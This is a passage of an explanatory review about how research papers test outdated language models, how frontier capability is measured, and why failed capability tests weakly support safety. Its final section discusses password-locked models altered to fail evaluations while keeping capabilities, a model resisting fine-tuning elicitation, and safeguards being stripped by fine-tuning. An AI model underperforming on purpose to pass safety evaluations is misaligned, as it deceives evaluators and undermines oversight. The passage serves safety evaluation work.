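In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched a large index of academic work for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They then used a language model to pick out the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as diagnosis, legal questions or programming. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

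### Placing models on one scale

The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates each model's capability C together with each benchmark's difficulty D and slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

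expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises beyond that. The capability scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The effect of a ten-point increase depends on the benchmark. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

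According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences between models' scores on the index are meaningful. When the index was new, a five-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model could complete with about a 50% success rate.

The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers whose model had a score. By that rule of thumb, the typical paper's model could handle tasks about a quarter as long as those the best model could handle. About 17% of papers tested the best model available. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common choice in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

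The index measures general capability, so it doesn't show how much worse a model would be at applying a particular codebook.

### Why the gap is smaller when papers give a test date

To find the best model available at the time of a test, the researchers needed the date of the test, and most papers don't give one. They assumed that it took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. The median gap depends heavily on this assumption:

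| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

Suppose researchers test the best model available and publish a year later. Their true gap is zero, but assuming a 180-day delay means comparing their model with everything released in the six months after the test. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so this six-month error adds roughly six points to the measured gap.

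Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and had a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52. If tests typically take place closer to a year than to six months before publication, that would explain most of the difference.

But these papers are unusual in other ways. Medical papers gave a date far more often than programming papers (28% against 5%), and papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so more often than papers on less familiar models. The dates also come only from papers whose full text was available, and relatively few of those are from 2026. The median gap was 2.21 points for papers published in 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards, so the mix of years could greatly affect the result. The 3.52 figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but it may not hold for the rest of the literature.

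The 14.84 figure is probably the most relevant for someone reading a paper on the day it appears, because it compares the tested model with what is available that day.

The headline figure also depends on which model "ChatGPT" refers to. About 1,900 of the scored papers named no version, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed these had used GPT-3.5. The full text named the model in 189 of them, and 119 of those had used a better one. Leaving out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version lowers the median gap to 7.49. Assuming they all used the best model then available in ChatGPT lowers it to 2.21. The gap stays above zero under every assumption, but its size is quite uncertain.

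*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) provides a separate measure for medicine that uses neither the index nor the guessed dates. It measures the time from the release of the newest model named in a paper to the paper's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

Slow research doesn't seem to be the main reason. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% used a model family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still under development were no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 such trials.

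### What the papers leave out

A reader could allow for an old model or a bare set-up if the paper described them. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained usable full texts for about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Of the 524 papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments, reasoning without the codebook lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy on one task and raised it on another, so a reader can't guess which way an unreported reasoning setting affected the results.

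The test date matters even when a paper names the model, because developers can change a model without announcing it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes leading models deciding whether people met written rules for insurance and immigration. Several results did not recur six weeks later with the same prompt, although nobody had announced a new version.

Prompting was the most often reported setting, with 71.9% of full texts describing their prompting strategy. A paper counted whether or not its strategy was good. On the voting game, a paper that described the one-line prompt would have counted the same as one that described the full codebook.

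Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. Two people coded a sample to check this figure. One person's labels alone would give 50.2% and the other's 58.6%, so "about half" is a fair summary. A general conclusion may be reasonable after testing a dozen leading models but is much less so after testing a single old one, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

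*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a narrower claim can be stated briefly. It names the four OpenAI models it tested, dates the tests to March–June 2025, and does not claim that the unstable results it found also occur in newer models.

### Would a better model have succeeded?

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the evaluations, so their audit can't determine whether a result reflects missing capability or poor elicitation. They say that a large gap doesn't make a paper's result wrong. A much stronger model may also fail if nobody tells it the annotators' rules.

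One of the audit's tests also gives weak evidence against old models being the main cause of negative findings in general. If they were, the gap between the models tested and the best models should be larger in papers with negative conclusions. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller than in papers with positive conclusions, a difference well within chance. The evidence is weak because the papers' tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

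Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much a poor set-up could matter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as an older model, no reasoning and no tools, to reach 9.9%. They estimated six of the nine steps from other comparisons, and the three they measured also changed the model's version. They also multiply the losses as if they were independent, which they probably aren't. The 9.9% is therefore a rough illustration of how losses might compound, not a measurement of how much a bare set-up lowers the score.

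### Recent models and readers' highlights

In October 2026, Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested recent models on a task where earlier ones had done badly (*More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?*, 2026). They asked seven models to rank the sentences of 215 web pages and compared the rankings with the sentences that readers had highlighted most on a platform run by the researchers' company. The score, average precision, is 1 if all of those sentences come first in the ranking.

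| Ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Order on the page | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best single model, zero-shot | 0.374 |
| All seven models combined, plus order on the page | 0.393 |
| A model with 3 billion weights, trained on readers' highlights | 0.435 |
| Half of the readers predicting the other half | 0.514 |

A new model had to beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best earlier model, by 0.02, a threshold set before the test. None did. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a gain of 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.026), so it is probably a little better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Letting it reason for longer didn't help. Two months of new releases had barely narrowed the gap to the small trained model.

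The prompt may be at fault, because it asked for the most important sentences and never mentioned highlighting. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore tried a prompt that asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight. Scores fell by 0.041 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.036 for Claude Opus 5.5. The new prompt told the models that readers choose memorable, surprising or quotable passages, not just topic sentences. If readers on this platform often highlight plain statements of the main point, that description would have misled the models.

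Part of the shortfall also comes from the readers, who often disagree with one another. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's earlier *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models from 2026 agreed with readers more than models from 2024 did. But none of the 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than two readers agreed with each other.

The small model's score shows that the text allows better predictions of what a crowd will mark, but some of what the model learned may be specific to the platform. It beat a model trained earlier on pages from fewer readers when both were tested on new pages from websites in its latest training data. It did worse than that model on pages from other websites, though there were only 11 of these.

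This result rules out the explanation that the earlier models were simply out of date, but it doesn't show that the recent models lack the capability. The recent models received no labelled examples or fine-tuning, and the researchers note that either might narrow the gap, as might other prompts.

### When a failed test is an argument for safety

A developer who wrongly concludes that a model can't help with a cyberattack may release it without safeguards.

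*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an "inability safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause severe harm. The evidence is the model's failure on substitute tasks. For instance, evaluators can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on producing a pathogen, since they can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon. The argument doesn't hold if the model failed only because the evaluators prompted it badly.

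Shah and colleagues define elicitation as finding the score that represents the model's full capabilities, using about as much effort as a motivated attacker would, which can include better prompts, more computation while the model answers, and fine-tuning. This is broader than getting a model to show what it can already do, because fine-tuning may also teach it something new. A safety evaluator therefore needs to know how much an attacker would have to supply. A capability that takes thousands of expert labels is much harder to obtain than one that takes a few examples, which almost anyone could provide.

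They give three reasons for making this effort before release:

- Anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, so evaluators should test it without them.
- Someone may find a better technique after release. In one case, tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other methods, improved results on a computer security benchmark up to 20-fold.
- Someone may have altered the model so that it fails the tests while keeping the capability, as with the password-locked models.

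Shah and colleagues admit that there is "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation to do, because further improvement is always possible. Evaluators could put in more effort than any attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too cautious and a poor use of effort. They leave the right amount open.

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the strength of the evidence from a failed test depends on how often the procedure would have succeeded if the model had the capability. Suppose evaluators initially give a model a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a model without it always fails. If their procedure works on 90% of models that have the capability, a failure lowers the probability to about 9%. If it works on only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 44%.

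To estimate that rate, evaluators need a reference model that they know has the capability. They could use password-locked models and improve their elicitation methods until they reliably unlock them. That stopping point would be valid only for models that respond to elicitation in the same way. A procedure that unlocks ordinary locked models could still miss most of the capability of a model that resists fine-tuning, as one of Le and colleagues' models did.
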